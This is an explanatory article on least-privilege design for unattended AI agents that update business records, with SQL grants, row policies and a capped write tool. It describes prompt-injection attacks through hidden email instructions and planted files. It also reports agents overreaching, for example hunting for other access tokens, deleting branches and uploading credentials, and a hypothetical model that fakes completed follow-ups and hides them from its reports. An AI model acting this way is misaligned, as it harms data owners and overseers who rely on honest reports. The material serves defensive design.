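# Least-privilege design for scheduled AI agents that write to business data unattended

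## What a scheduled writing agent is and how it can do damage

A scheduled AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A timer starts it with a saved prompt. The tools are functions the model can call, such as searching a mailbox, running a shell command or changing a row in a database. Companies use these agents for recurring office work such as labelling new tickets, assigning them to staff and compiling weekly reports. Many scheduled agents only read and summarise, but some also write, which means they change records that other people and programs rely on. They often do so in an unattended run, where no person can approve actions, answer questions or interrupt the agent before its actions take effect. In a supervised run, a person either approves actions or watches and can stop them.

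Under least-privilege design, the agent's owner limits it in advance to the permissions its task needs, for only as long as the task needs them, so that a run that goes wrong can do little harm. The rule is about fifty years old in computer security, but it is harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program because the model picks its actions during the run, based partly on text that strangers wrote.

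Suppose a company has an agent that reads about 150 emails from customers and suppliers each weeknight and updates two fields, status and follow-up date, in a customer database of 40,000 records. If every email concerns a different customer, the agent changes about 300 values in 150 records a night, which is less than 0.4 percent of the records. An ordinary employee's login might give it access to every field in all 40,000.

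### How one run goes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents the scheduling feature of its programming agent, Claude Code, in enough detail for readers to follow a run from start to finish. Anthropic launched the feature as "routines" on 14 April 2026 in *Introducing routines in Claude Code* and has since renamed it "scheduled tasks".

The owner writes the prompt once, chooses a schedule, and selects the code repositories, environment and outside services the run may use. At the set time, Anthropic's servers start a new session and give the model the saved prompt as its task. Anthropic specifies that this prompt cannot count as consent to anything the agent does later in the run, because the scheduled start shows only that an authorised session on the owner's account saved the text earlier.

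The session then copies the repositories and applies the environment's network rules. It loads environment variables, which are named values that programs in the session can read. These often include keys and passwords. The session also gets access to connectors, which link it to the owner's accounts at services such as Slack or Google Drive.

The model then reads the inbox. In the invented company's case, this adds 150 emails to the text it works from, so its actions now depend on both the owner's prompt and whatever the senders wrote. It calls one tool to find the customer's record and another to write the new status, then uses the second tool again to write the date. Each write changes the live record immediately unless a check stops it. When the model has worked through the inbox, the session ends and the run appears in a history list.

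That list shows little about the quality of the work. Anthropic marks a run "Succeeded" when the session ends without a reported failure, and it warns that the label does not show whether the agent completed the task. A run that wrote wrong statuses therefore looks the same in the list as one that wrote the right ones, and somebody has to open the run and read the transcript to tell them apart.

### Who approves a write during the run

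As late as June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described runs without approval prompts, in which the model could use every tool of every included connector, including tools that write data. By November, the company had added an automated check. New runs on its servers now normally begin in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. The owner still cannot choose the mode when creating a task.

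A run can now also stop and wait for an answer when an action matches a rule that requires a prompt, or when the classifier has blocked too many actions. Anthropic sets that limit at three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". If a prompt appears at two in the morning and waits until nine, a person decides on that one action, but the actions the classifier allowed before then have already happened without human review.

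Two defaults have not changed since June. Anthropic includes all of the owner's connectors in a new task, with their write tools, unless the owner removes them. The agent also acts under the owner's own accounts, so code changes carry the owner's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the owner's Slack account. The default environment blocks internet hosts outside a standard list, but the block does not restrict connectors because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so an agent that cannot open an unknown website may still be able to post to a chat channel.

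Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work outside programming, leaves more of the decision to the owner. *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists the approval mode among the settings in the manual form for a new task. The mode's effect depends on a separate permission that the owner gives each connector tool. The table is based on the rules in *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

| Approval mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always ask" |
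|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks the owner | Asks the owner |
| Auto | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Asks the owner |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks the owner |

Owners can also block a tool outright, and the block applies in every mode. If a tool is set to "Always ask" and nobody is there to respond, the scheduled task may wait or may finish without the tool. An owner who wants neither can choose "Allow for all scheduled runs", which removes the approval prompt for that task.

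The Auto row matters most for the customer database. If the owner tires of prompts and sets the database's update tool to "Always allow", that removes the automated check as well as the prompt, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Whoever built the connector decides whether overwriting a status counts as destructive.

OpenAI's ChatGPT also has scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an action that sends a message or changes external data may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the owner reviews it. Subscribers on most paid plans can also have a new Gmail message start a task, up to 30 times an hour across all their event-triggered tasks. Unless the owner filters by sender or subject, anyone who knows the address can start a run. The settings matter even more for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's *Automations* warns that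 an automation with full access may change files, run commands and use the network without asking.

According to *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, from the workplace-agent vendor Glean, scheduled agents run from start to finish with no confirmation for each run, and administrators decide in advance which write tools may work that way. Glean also advises customers to avoid using email inboxes as a source unless they trust their spam and malware filtering. The invented company cannot fully follow that advice because its agent's job is to read the inbox.

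### Permissions and effective authority

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named least privilege as one of eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule: a subject should hold only the privileges essential to its assigned task, and it should lose any extra right as soon as the action that required it is over. The time limit is easy to neglect with a scheduled agent. If the nightly run takes half an hour and the agent's database password never expires, a thief could use the password during the other 23 and a half hours of the day, when the agent doesn't need it.

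A list of granted permissions can understate what an agent can do. Its effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach. Suppose the agent's database account can change only two fields, but an administrator's password sits in an environment variable in the same session. The agent's effective authority is then the administrator's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

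An agent can also inherit authority from its owner. GitHub lets administrators protect a branch of code against direct changes, but a Claude Code run on Anthropic's servers pushes with the access its owner connected, so the run can bypass any rule that this access can bypass. Other software can extend an agent's authority. If the company's order system cancels open orders whenever a customer's status changes to "closed", an agent that has permission to edit the status field can in effect cancel orders.

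*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how an outsider can use such authority. A compiler on a shared computer had the right to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the system didn't tie each use of that right to the person the compiler was working for. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for that person's ends.

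Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. Someone without an account in the customer database can then use the agent's account by sending it an email. Zhang and colleagues link this weakness to an old problem in computer design, where storing code and data in the same memory allows data to be treated as commands. Language models blur the distinction further because the text they read drives their planning.

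Labeling untrusted text helps to some extent. When an outside program starts a Claude Code task over the web and sends text with it, Anthropic wraps that text in a block that identifies it as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. This protection depends on how reliably the model obeys the label, whereas a missing database permission blocks an action whatever the model does.

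### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Prompt injection is one of them, and the other three require no attacker.

Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior, is when an agent goes beyond what its owner asked for on its own initiative. In incidents that Anthropic logged and attributes to overreach, agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database. In the customer database, an agent asked only for a status and a date might find two records for one firm, merge them and delete the spare. Even if that merge is correct, the owner never authorised it, and the agent could later merge the records of two different firms with similar names.

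Anthropic defines an honest mistake as one in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In a business, an agent might empty a table that looks like a leftover import but that the live database still uses. A simpler mistake is to write the wrong value to the right field of the right record, which can happen well within the agent's permissions. For example, when a customer writes that its office is closed until Monday, the agent might set the customer's status to "closed".

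A supplier in a dispute over an unpaid bill could attempt prompt injection by sending an email with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to mark the dispute as settled. A sender could also ask the agent to reply with the contact details of the company's twenty largest customers.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. It might have learned in training to value a high completion rate, and so record follow-ups that never took place and omit those false entries from its nightly summary. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it did not see such behaviour in practice, though it tested every model for it before release. This is one developer's account of its own models at one time, so it gives an owner little reason to rule out this cause.

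Anthropic concludes from the list that the defence is to block the action, whatever caused it. The same reasoning applies to permissions. An account without the right to delete cannot delete, whether the attempt came from misplaced zeal, a hidden instruction or a hostile goal, so the designer doesn't need to guess the motive in advance. Permissions help less with the customer whose office was closed until Monday, because the company wants its agent to set statuses, and no permission can allow the right ones and block the wrong ones.

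### Three kinds of harm

Damage to business data takes three forms, which differ in what the agent needs to cause them and how soon anyone notices.

To leak data, an agent needs access to confidential information and a way to send it to someone who should not have it, such as an email reply, a web request or a message in a shared channel. Once sent, the information cannot be recalled. Even strict limits on database writes do not prevent leaks, because the agent can send data without changing any customer records.

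An agent damages data when it replaces a true value with a false one. A wrong follow-up date looks like a right one, so the first sign of trouble may be a customer complaining that nobody called. The time between a bad write and its discovery is the exposure window, and a scheduled agent keeps writing throughout it. If the agent misreads a common phrase and the sales team discovers the fault after five runs, the agent will have processed about 750 emails with that fault. Staff may also have acted on the results by then, dropping an active customer or chasing one who had already paid.

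Data is destroyed when the earlier content is gone, as after a deletion or a mass overwrite. Someone usually notices the loss of a whole table the next morning, and a company with a recent backup can repair much of it. Writing wrong data can also destroy data, because even an ordinary update to the status field erases the old status unless the database keeps a history. Without one, somebody who catches the mistake within the hour still has to work out what the field used to contain.

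### Four views on what should limit the agent

There are four views on where in a run designers should place the main safeguard. The first is to limit write permissions so that the agent can change only its write targets, the exact places and operations the job requires, which here means updates to two fields. The second is to keep the workspace as empty as possible, because an agent cannot leak data or misuse a password that is not there. The workspace is everything a run can read, including files, connected accounts, environment variables, memory and the network. The third is to have a person or a second model check each proposed write, if necessary in a staging area that holds changes back from the live records. The fourth is to make writes reversible, on the expectation that some bad writes will get past every barrier. A write is reversible if the system keeps the earlier state and can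 restore it within a known period.

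## Restricting what the agent can write

Supporters of narrow write permissions argue that instructions are a weak safeguard. An agent can disobey a saved prompt that tells it to change only two fields, but it can't change a field it has no permission to write to. Even a very obedient model would sometimes break the rule. If it kept to the two fields in 99.9 percent of its writes and made 300 writes a night, it would still change something else about three times every two working weeks.

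GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs AI agents inside GitHub's automation service. Its designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and they set its limits accordingly. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities warns that relying on prompts, or on assurances that "the agent will only do X", without a hard authorization boundary invites prompt injection.

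Anthropic's scheduled tasks show that an enforced limit can later become only a default behavior. In July 2026, according to Anthropic, a run could push code only to branches whose names began with "claude/" unless the owner changed a setting for that repository. By November the prefix was no longer enforced, and Anthropic now states that Claude uses it unless the prompt directs it to another branch. An owner who wants a firm limit has to set branch rules on GitHub that the connected account cannot bypass.

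### Listing the writes the job needs

Before granting any access, the owner lists every change the job requires in a write-target specification. For each change, the specification gives the operation, resource, field, permitted values and maximum number per run. The customer database specification has three rows. Assume that 400 of the 40,000 customers are key accounts, which only staff should edit.

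| Operation | Resource | Field | Permitted values | Maximum per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Existing record of a standard customer | status | active, waiting, follow_up | 200 records |
| Update | The same record | follow_up_date | Today to 180 days ahead | The same 200 records |
| Insert | Run log | summary | Text of up to 2,000 characters | 1 entry |

The cap of 200 allows a third more emails than the usual 150. The list of statuses omits "closed" because closing a customer cancels its open orders. Staff have to close customers themselves. An agent that misreads "our office is closed until Monday" can no longer close the customer, though it can still pick the wrong status from the remaining three.

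Workflow authors on GitHub can already specify what an agent may write. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an author can let an agent add labels to issues, restrict it to the labels "bug" and "enhancement", and cap it at three per run. An agent with permission to update issues can change only the fields the author has enabled. Most operations have a default maximum of one per run, but some defaults are looser. For example, an agent allowed to remove labels can remove any label unless the author lists which ones it may remove.

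Microsoft suggests building roles around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", because a role built for a whole department includes permissions the agent never uses. It also recommends limiting each role by resource, data and operation.

### Giving the agent its own identity

The next step is to give the agent its own account. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a written purpose, and advises against shared passwords and reused service accounts. If three agents share one password, the company cannot cut off one without stopping the other two, and it cannot tell from its logs which agent made a change. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised the action or under what role.

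Anthropic's scheduled tasks don't follow this advice because they act through the task owner's accounts. A company can still follow it for its own database by building a connector that always logs in as the agent, no matter who owns the task.

AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* places broad limits on the role the agent runs under and narrower ones on temporary credentials for a single task. When the agent works on a user's behalf, the user's own rights also limit what it can do. AWS also recommends a permission boundary, a cap on the role's permissions that holds even if someone later widens the role's own policies. Without one, an agent with the right to edit policies could raise its own privileges.

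The same danger applies to any file that stores the agent's limits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the system to compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of a workflow's configuration and check it before the workflow runs. This check detects edits made after the hash was computed, but someone who controls the source repository can change the limits and generate a new, valid hash.

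### Granting the writes in the database

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can enforce most of the specification itself. Its *GRANT* documentation shows that permissions to read, insert and update can each be limited to individual columns. The following commands create an account for the agent that can read six columns and change two.

```sql
CREATE ROLE crm_agent LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (id, name, email, segment, status, follow_up_date)
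  ON customers TO crm_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status, follow_up_date)
  ON customers TO crm_agent;
```

The account has no right to insert or delete customers, so it cannot merge two records by removing one of them. An earlier grant on the whole table would override the column list. The owner can check for one by logging in as the agent and querying a built-in view, which shows a table-wide grant as a grant on every column, according to PostgreSQL's *column_privileges*. The view should show update rights on only two columns of the customer table.

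Column grants apply to every row in the table. To protect the key accounts, the owner adds row-level security, which checks each row against a policy before letting a database user read or change it.

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY staff_all ON customers TO sales_staff
  USING (true) WITH CHECK (true);

CREATE POLICY agent_read ON customers FOR SELECT TO crm_agent
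  USING (true);

CREATE POLICY agent_write ON customers FOR UPDATE TO crm_agent
  USING (segment = 'standard')
  WITH CHECK (
    status IN ('active', 'waiting', 'follow_up')
    AND follow_up_date BETWEEN current_date AND current_date + 180
  );
```

The `USING` clause selects the rows the agent may change, and `WITH CHECK` tests each row as it would look after the change. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that turning on row security denies access to every ordinary account that no policy covers, so without the staff policy, the table would look empty to the sales team.

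A row policy cannot replace the column grants. *Column Level Security*, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, points out that a policy that lets users update their own posts also lets them change every column of those posts.

The database's response to a forbidden write depends on which limit the write breaks. In PostgreSQL's own example, an ordinary user gets a "permission denied" error when she tries to change a forbidden column, and a different error when she enters a forbidden value. When she tries to change another user's row, she gets no error, only a report that zero rows were updated. An agent could mistake that for success and list the change in its summary, so the program that runs the update should treat zero rows as a failure.

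`WITH CHECK` also has a side effect that would break the example agent, which writes the status first and the date second. If a customer's existing follow-up date was last Tuesday, the database rejects the first write because the resulting row has a date in the past, even though the new status is valid. The agent therefore has to write both fields in one statement.

Superusers always bypass row security, and a table's owner normally does too, so the agent's account must not own the customer table. When several ordinary policies apply, a row needs to satisfy only one of them. If someone later adds the agent to the sales staff role, the staff policy therefore lets it edit key accounts. A policy marked "restrictive" prevents this because a row must satisfy it as well as at least one ordinary policy.

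A value constraint applies to every account, including the table's owner. The company could use one to reject any status outside the four it recognises, while the policy limits the agent to three of them. Constraints also suit the run log, where the agent should be able to add entries but never change them.

```sql
CREATE TABLE run_log (
  run_date date NOT NULL DEFAULT current_date UNIQUE,
  summary  text NOT NULL CHECK (char_length(summary) <= 2000)
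);

GRANT INSERT (summary) ON run_log TO crm_agent;
```

The agent may fill in only the summary. The table is insert-only, and the database sets the date and rejects a second entry for the same day, so the agent can't rewrite last week's summary or add another to hide it. Keeping the earlier entries also helps when someone needs to restore old values.

Office software rarely offers permissions as narrow as a column grant. The nearest equivalent is a token (a credential issued to a program) that works only for particular files or pages. Google Drive has a permission that limits an app to files it created or that the user opened with it, and Notion limits an integration to the pages connected to it and the pages beneath them. A token for one spreadsheet still lets the agent overwrite every cell in it. The owner can get closer to a column grant by giving the agent its own small spreadsheet and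 having the main one read from it.

### A narrow tool, a cap and an expiring password

These grants limit which fields and rows the agent can change, but not how many rows it changes in a night. If the agent can write its own database commands, a single statement, `UPDATE customers SET status = 'waiting', follow_up_date = current_date`, overwrites both fields for all 39,600 standard customers without breaking any of the rules above.

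A narrow tool limits what the model can write. Instead of a general database tool, the model gets one function that takes a customer number, a status and a date.

```python
MAX_WRITES = 200
writes = 0

def set_follow_up(customer_id, status, follow_up_date):
    global writes
    if writes >= MAX_WRITES:
        raise PermissionError("write limit reached for this run")
    writes += 1
    result = db.execute(
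        "UPDATE customers SET status = %s, follow_up_date = %s "
        "WHERE id = %s",
        (status, follow_up_date, customer_id))
    if result.rowcount != 1:
        raise LookupError("no record changed")
```

Customer numbers are unique, so each call changes at most one record and 200 calls change at most 200 records. The tool logs in as `crm_agent`, and the database grants and policies still apply to everything it does. The program must run outside any environment where the agent can run commands. Otherwise the agent could restart it and reset the counter, or read the database password and write its own SQL.

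Checking each call at the moment of use is an old principle in computer security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies it to language models. According to the review, the agent needs a valid credential, and the system must also establish that the right person authorised the specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context. Microsoft likewise advises that every downstream service recheck the agent's role and scope on each call, since an attacker will look for the one service that relies on the others' checks.

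A password that works only during the run reduces the exposure further. AWS recommends credentials that last between 15 and 60 minutes, and PostgreSQL can give a password an expiry time. For a half-hour run that starts at 2 a.m., the scheduler could set a new password and expiry time each night.

```sql
ALTER ROLE crm_agent PASSWORD 'a new random value'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-11-17 02:45:00+00';
```

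A thief who copies this password at 2:30 has 15 minutes to log in with it. The expiry time does not end a connection that is already open, so the scheduler should also close the agent's connections when the run finishes. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and putting the time limit on its rights. The logs then show every night's run under the same identity.

### Separating the proposal from the write

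A stricter design gives the agent no write permission. The agent only proposes changes, and a fixed program with no language model in it checks the proposals and carries out those that pass. GitHub calls its version "safe outputs".

The agent in a GitHub workflow runs with read-only access. When it wants to open an issue, it calls a tool that looks like an ordinary "create issue" function but only checks the structure of the request and appends it as a line to a file. After the agent exits, the system passes the file to a separate job that has write permission. That job should have only the access its task requires, so a job that creates issues has no permission to change code. GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify a repository.

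The GitHub specification requires the second job to run its checks in a fixed order. The job first checks each request's structure again and counts the requests of each type against the maximum. It then removes dangerous content from the text and filters links. If a request names another repository, the job rejects it unless the name exactly matches one on a list of permitted targets. The job contacts GitHub to make the change only after completing these steps. One invalid request does not affect the rest of the batch, but the job rejects the whole batch if it exceeds the maximum, so if an agent limited to three pull requests proposes four, the job creates none of them.

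That rule is severe, and a company could reasonably choose a different one for its customer database. On a night with 210 emails, rejecting everything would leave 210 customers without a follow-up date, while accepting the first 200 proposals and holding the rest would leave only ten. But if a faulty or hijacked agent produced the surplus, the first 200 proposals are no more trustworthy than the last ten, and rejecting them all is safer.

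To adopt the split, the company would move the update rights from the agent's account to the checking program's. The agent would receive only the right to insert rows into a table of proposed changes, which serves as the staging area. The program can then apply rules that a grant cannot express. For example, it could accept a change only if the email came from an address belonging to the customer whose record would change. A supplier's hidden instruction could then affect the supplier's own record but not a competitor's.

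This rule has a weakness when the agent reads all 150 emails in one session. An agent under a supplier's influence could propose a change to another customer's record and attribute it to an email that customer really sent that night. Starting a separate session for each email prevents this, provided that the program, not the agent, records which email each session received. GitHub restricts the targets of comments in a similar way. By default, a comment goes to the issue or pull request that started the workflow, and the specification requires the system to take that item's number from its own trusted records. The agent may choose the number only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed any target.

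The split makes workflows somewhat less flexible. The consultancy SSW notes that writes happen only at the end of a workflow, so a step that depends on the result of an earlier write has to go into a separate workflow. GitHub partly works around this with temporary identifiers. An agent can use one to refer to an issue that does not exist yet, and the second job replaces it with the real issue number.

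The checking program can itself become a confused deputy. The GitHub specification describes an attack in which an agent plants a folder among its working files, with settings that name a different repository. A server that holds a GitHub token later searches those files for the right copy of the repository and may choose the planted one. GitHub's main countermeasure is to check a list of declared copies before searching. According to the specification, a planted folder can still determine what content goes into a permitted push, and an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within every configured limit. The specification is GitHub's working draft for its own software, so it is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence of how well the design resists attack.

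### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the email

Many agents choose each action after reading the result of the last one, so any email they read can influence what they do next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an alternative called plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a capable language model, lists every step before the agent reads any outside text. An executor then carries out the steps in order, and text it reads along the way cannot add a step or change the sequence.

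The executor also receives only the tools its current step needs. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, the first step calculates a total and the second emails the result. During the calculation, the executor has a calculator but no email tool, so it cannot send anything even if text it reads persuades it to try.

Recurring work suits this design because the steps rarely change. The company could write the plan once, as ordinary code: fetch the new emails, have the model extract a status and a date from each, find the sender's record, write both fields, and add a summary to the log. An email asking for the contact details of the twenty largest customers would achieve nothing, because no step in the plan sends a reply.

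The fixed plan does not protect the data that passes between the steps. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report online and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot change the plan but can put a phishing message into the summary. Similarly, white text in a supplier's email could still cause the model to extract the wrong status.

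One proposed design has a separate, quarantined model read the untrusted text and return only data in a strict format. In the customer database, that format would allow three statuses and 181 dates. An attacker could influence which status and date the model picks but could not pass a sentence, a link or a command through it.

A fixed plan also handles unexpected events poorly. If the email server returns an error, the simplest executor has no step for handling it. Del Rosario and colleagues discuss agents that revise the plan when this happens, but a planner that reads outside text while revising gives an attacker another chance to change the steps. Passing the planner only a fixed error code is safer.

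### What a permitted write sets off

A status change can trigger other actions besides cancelling orders. Other software might email a customer whose status becomes "waiting", or release a payment when a supplier's dispute becomes "settled". An agent that can edit these status fields can therefore trigger emails and payments without having permission to send email or pay suppliers.

A cap on rows limits such effects only indirectly. If each status change emails a customer, 200 permitted writes send 200 emails, and restoring the old statuses does not recall them. If each email also creates a task for a salesperson, the team starts the day with 200 tasks.

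Agents can trigger other agents in the same way. GitHub's safe outputs include an operation that starts other workflows, with a default limit of three per run, and the specification lists chains of these workflows as one way an agent could exhaust resources. Claude Code can start a scheduled task, which runs with its own connectors, whenever someone opens a pull request. A nightly agent that is only allowed to open pull requests could therefore trigger a second agent that has permission to post in Slack.

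To find these effects, the owner can add a sixth column to the write-target specification, listing everything that reacts to each permitted value. This includes database triggers, automation rules in the customer software, notifications to other systems, and scheduled jobs that read the field later. Each reaction may cause another, so the owner follows the chain to its end. The simplest way to prevent a dangerous reaction is to not let the agent write the value that starts it, as the specification does with "closed". Because the agent has a separate identity, the order system can instead ignore status changes made by `crm_agent` until a person confirms them. The company could also give the agent a field called `suggested_status`, which no other software reacts to.

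### How permissions widen

Narrow permissions tend to widen over time. Microsoft describes how this typically happens: a team gives an agent broad read access because the job seems harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than it meant to because redesigning the role would take time. AWS similarly warns against expanding an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error without asking whether it should have attempted the action. If the agent reads email from strangers, an access error may be the first sign of an attack.

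Permissions that look safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection seems low-risk, but the agent can combine data from all of them and take a series of actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation, along with enforcing the rules while the agent runs. A write-target specification for a single database therefore needs an accompanying list of every other system the agent can change.

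AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends immediate alerts when someone changes an agent's permissions, weekly reviews of automated findings, and formal reviews by people, more often for agents that can write to production data. AWS also sells a tool that compares an agent's permissions with its activity logs and suggests which ones to remove. The logs are useful for finding permissions the agent never uses, but less reliable for deciding which ones it should have. If the agent overreached last month, the logs will include permissions it used but didn't need, so a person still has to check the suggestions against the work the agent is meant to do.

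### The worst case in numbers

One way to compare the limits is by how many customer records the agent could damage if all its writes were wrong. The table assumes that someone checks the agent's work after every fifth run and stops the agent if they find a fault.

| Limits in force | Fields at risk | Records at risk in one run | Records at risk after five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee's login | All | 40,000 | 40,000 |
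| Column grants and row policy, with free SQL | 2 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| The same grants and policy, with the narrow tool and a cap of 200 | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |

Column grants give the other fields strong protection but barely reduce the number of records at risk. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the cap of 200 records a night, which also slows any damage. Under the cap, a faulty agent would need 198 weeknights, almost 40 weeks, to reach every standard customer, whereas with an employee's login it could reach them all in one run.

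The ceiling of 1,000 records, or 2.5 percent of the database, depends on the weekly check as much as on the cap. If nobody compares the agent's writes with the emails for a month of 22 weeknights, the ceiling rises to 4,400 records. A lower cap would reduce it, but with a cap of 160, the agent would run out of writes on any night with more than 160 emails. Testing is needed to determine whether the agent can still finish the job with permissions that tight.

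The calculation also depends on the narrow tool being the agent's only route to the database. An administrator's password anywhere in the agent's workspace would put all 40,000 records back at risk.

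## Keeping sensitive data and credentials out of the workspace

Supporters of an empty workspace rely on the fact that an agent cannot leak data it cannot read, even when an attacker controls the agent completely. If a nightly run has no route to the system that stores customers' bank details, no hidden instruction can make the agent extract them.

Defences that depend on recognising an attack offer less assurance than keeping sensitive data out of the workspace. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a check denies forbidden access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", makes the same objection in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to filters that vendors claim catch 95 percent of attacks. He calls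 95 percent a failing grade in web security.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with repeatedly revised attacks. According to Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025), the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. In a separate contest with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 people defeated all the defences.

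Newer results look much better. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. None of 720 attack attempts, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a supplier who hid an instruction in one email every weeknight for a year would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

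### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three properties that lets an attacker steal data through an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it and advises that an agent should have no more than two of the rule's three properties within a session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
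|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] Can change state or communicate externally |
| If a job needs all three | Avoid the combination | Do not let the agent run autonomously; require human approval or another reliable check |

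The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in its third property, which includes changing state. Changing state means altering anything that lasts, such as a database record. An agent that empties a table on an attacker's instructions sends nothing out, so only the Rule of Two covers the attack.

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data, and Meta later changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied to Willison that property B includes any system that matters to the user's security. By that definition, the live customer database is a sensitive system even if the company removes every confidential column, and an agent without B can write only in places such as a sandbox cut off from live systems.

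### Which property to remove from the email agent

The nightly agent has all three Rule of Two properties, because it reads email from strangers, has access to the customer database and changes records there. Meta shows how to remove each property from a similar agent, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot.

Email-Bot could remove A by processing messages only from trusted senders. But the nightly agent has to read email from new customers, and the filter would still admit email from the supplier with the unpaid bill, who is already an established contact. Email-Bot could remove C by writing only to trusted recipients or by having a person approve each draft. Nobody is available to approve drafts at 2 a.m., and Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule when human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

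The company should remove property B, which it can do by combining two measures from the previous section: each email gets a separate session, and the model returns only a status and a date, which a fixed program writes to the customer's record. If a hidden instruction in an email then takes over the model, the attacker can read only the email they sent.

Separate sessions are necessary here because the inbox contains private data. In a single session, the supplier's hidden instruction would be in the model's context alongside 149 messages from other people. The disadvantage is that the model can't use one email to make sense of another, such as a correction a customer sends ten minutes after the original.

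The company should also remove the agent's tools for sending messages and opening web pages, which the job does not need. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. Without these tools, the agent would no longer have all three parts, even if it kept its access to the database. It would still not satisfy the Rule of Two, because it could change live records.

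### Why a property lasts for the whole session

A model's context keeps everything it has read during a session, so withdrawing its access to a database does not erase the records it has already read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore treats a session's properties as "sticky". In the proposed system, the program that issues credentials records every property a session has ever had and refuses any request that would complete the forbidden combination of properties. Sub-agents inherit this record, and the agent cannot clear it by asking for a new session.

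Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, using settings they chose. An agent summarising issues (bug reports and requests) in a public code repository follows a hidden instruction and starts gaining access to private repositories at minute 92. At minute 96 it tries to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository, and the system blocks it. Just after minute 110, the system withdraws the agent's access to all the private code. The agent tries again at minute 125, and the system blocks it again because the private code may still be in the agent's context.

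Meta is less strict and allows an agent to browse the internet before gaining access to internal systems, provided that the agent permanently loses its ability to communicate at the switch. Parkinson and colleagues' system would block this, since the session would by then have had all three properties. Meta's order still prevents a leak because the agent reads nothing private until it can no longer send anything. However, any instruction the agent read on the internet remains in its context, so it must also lose the ability to change internal records.

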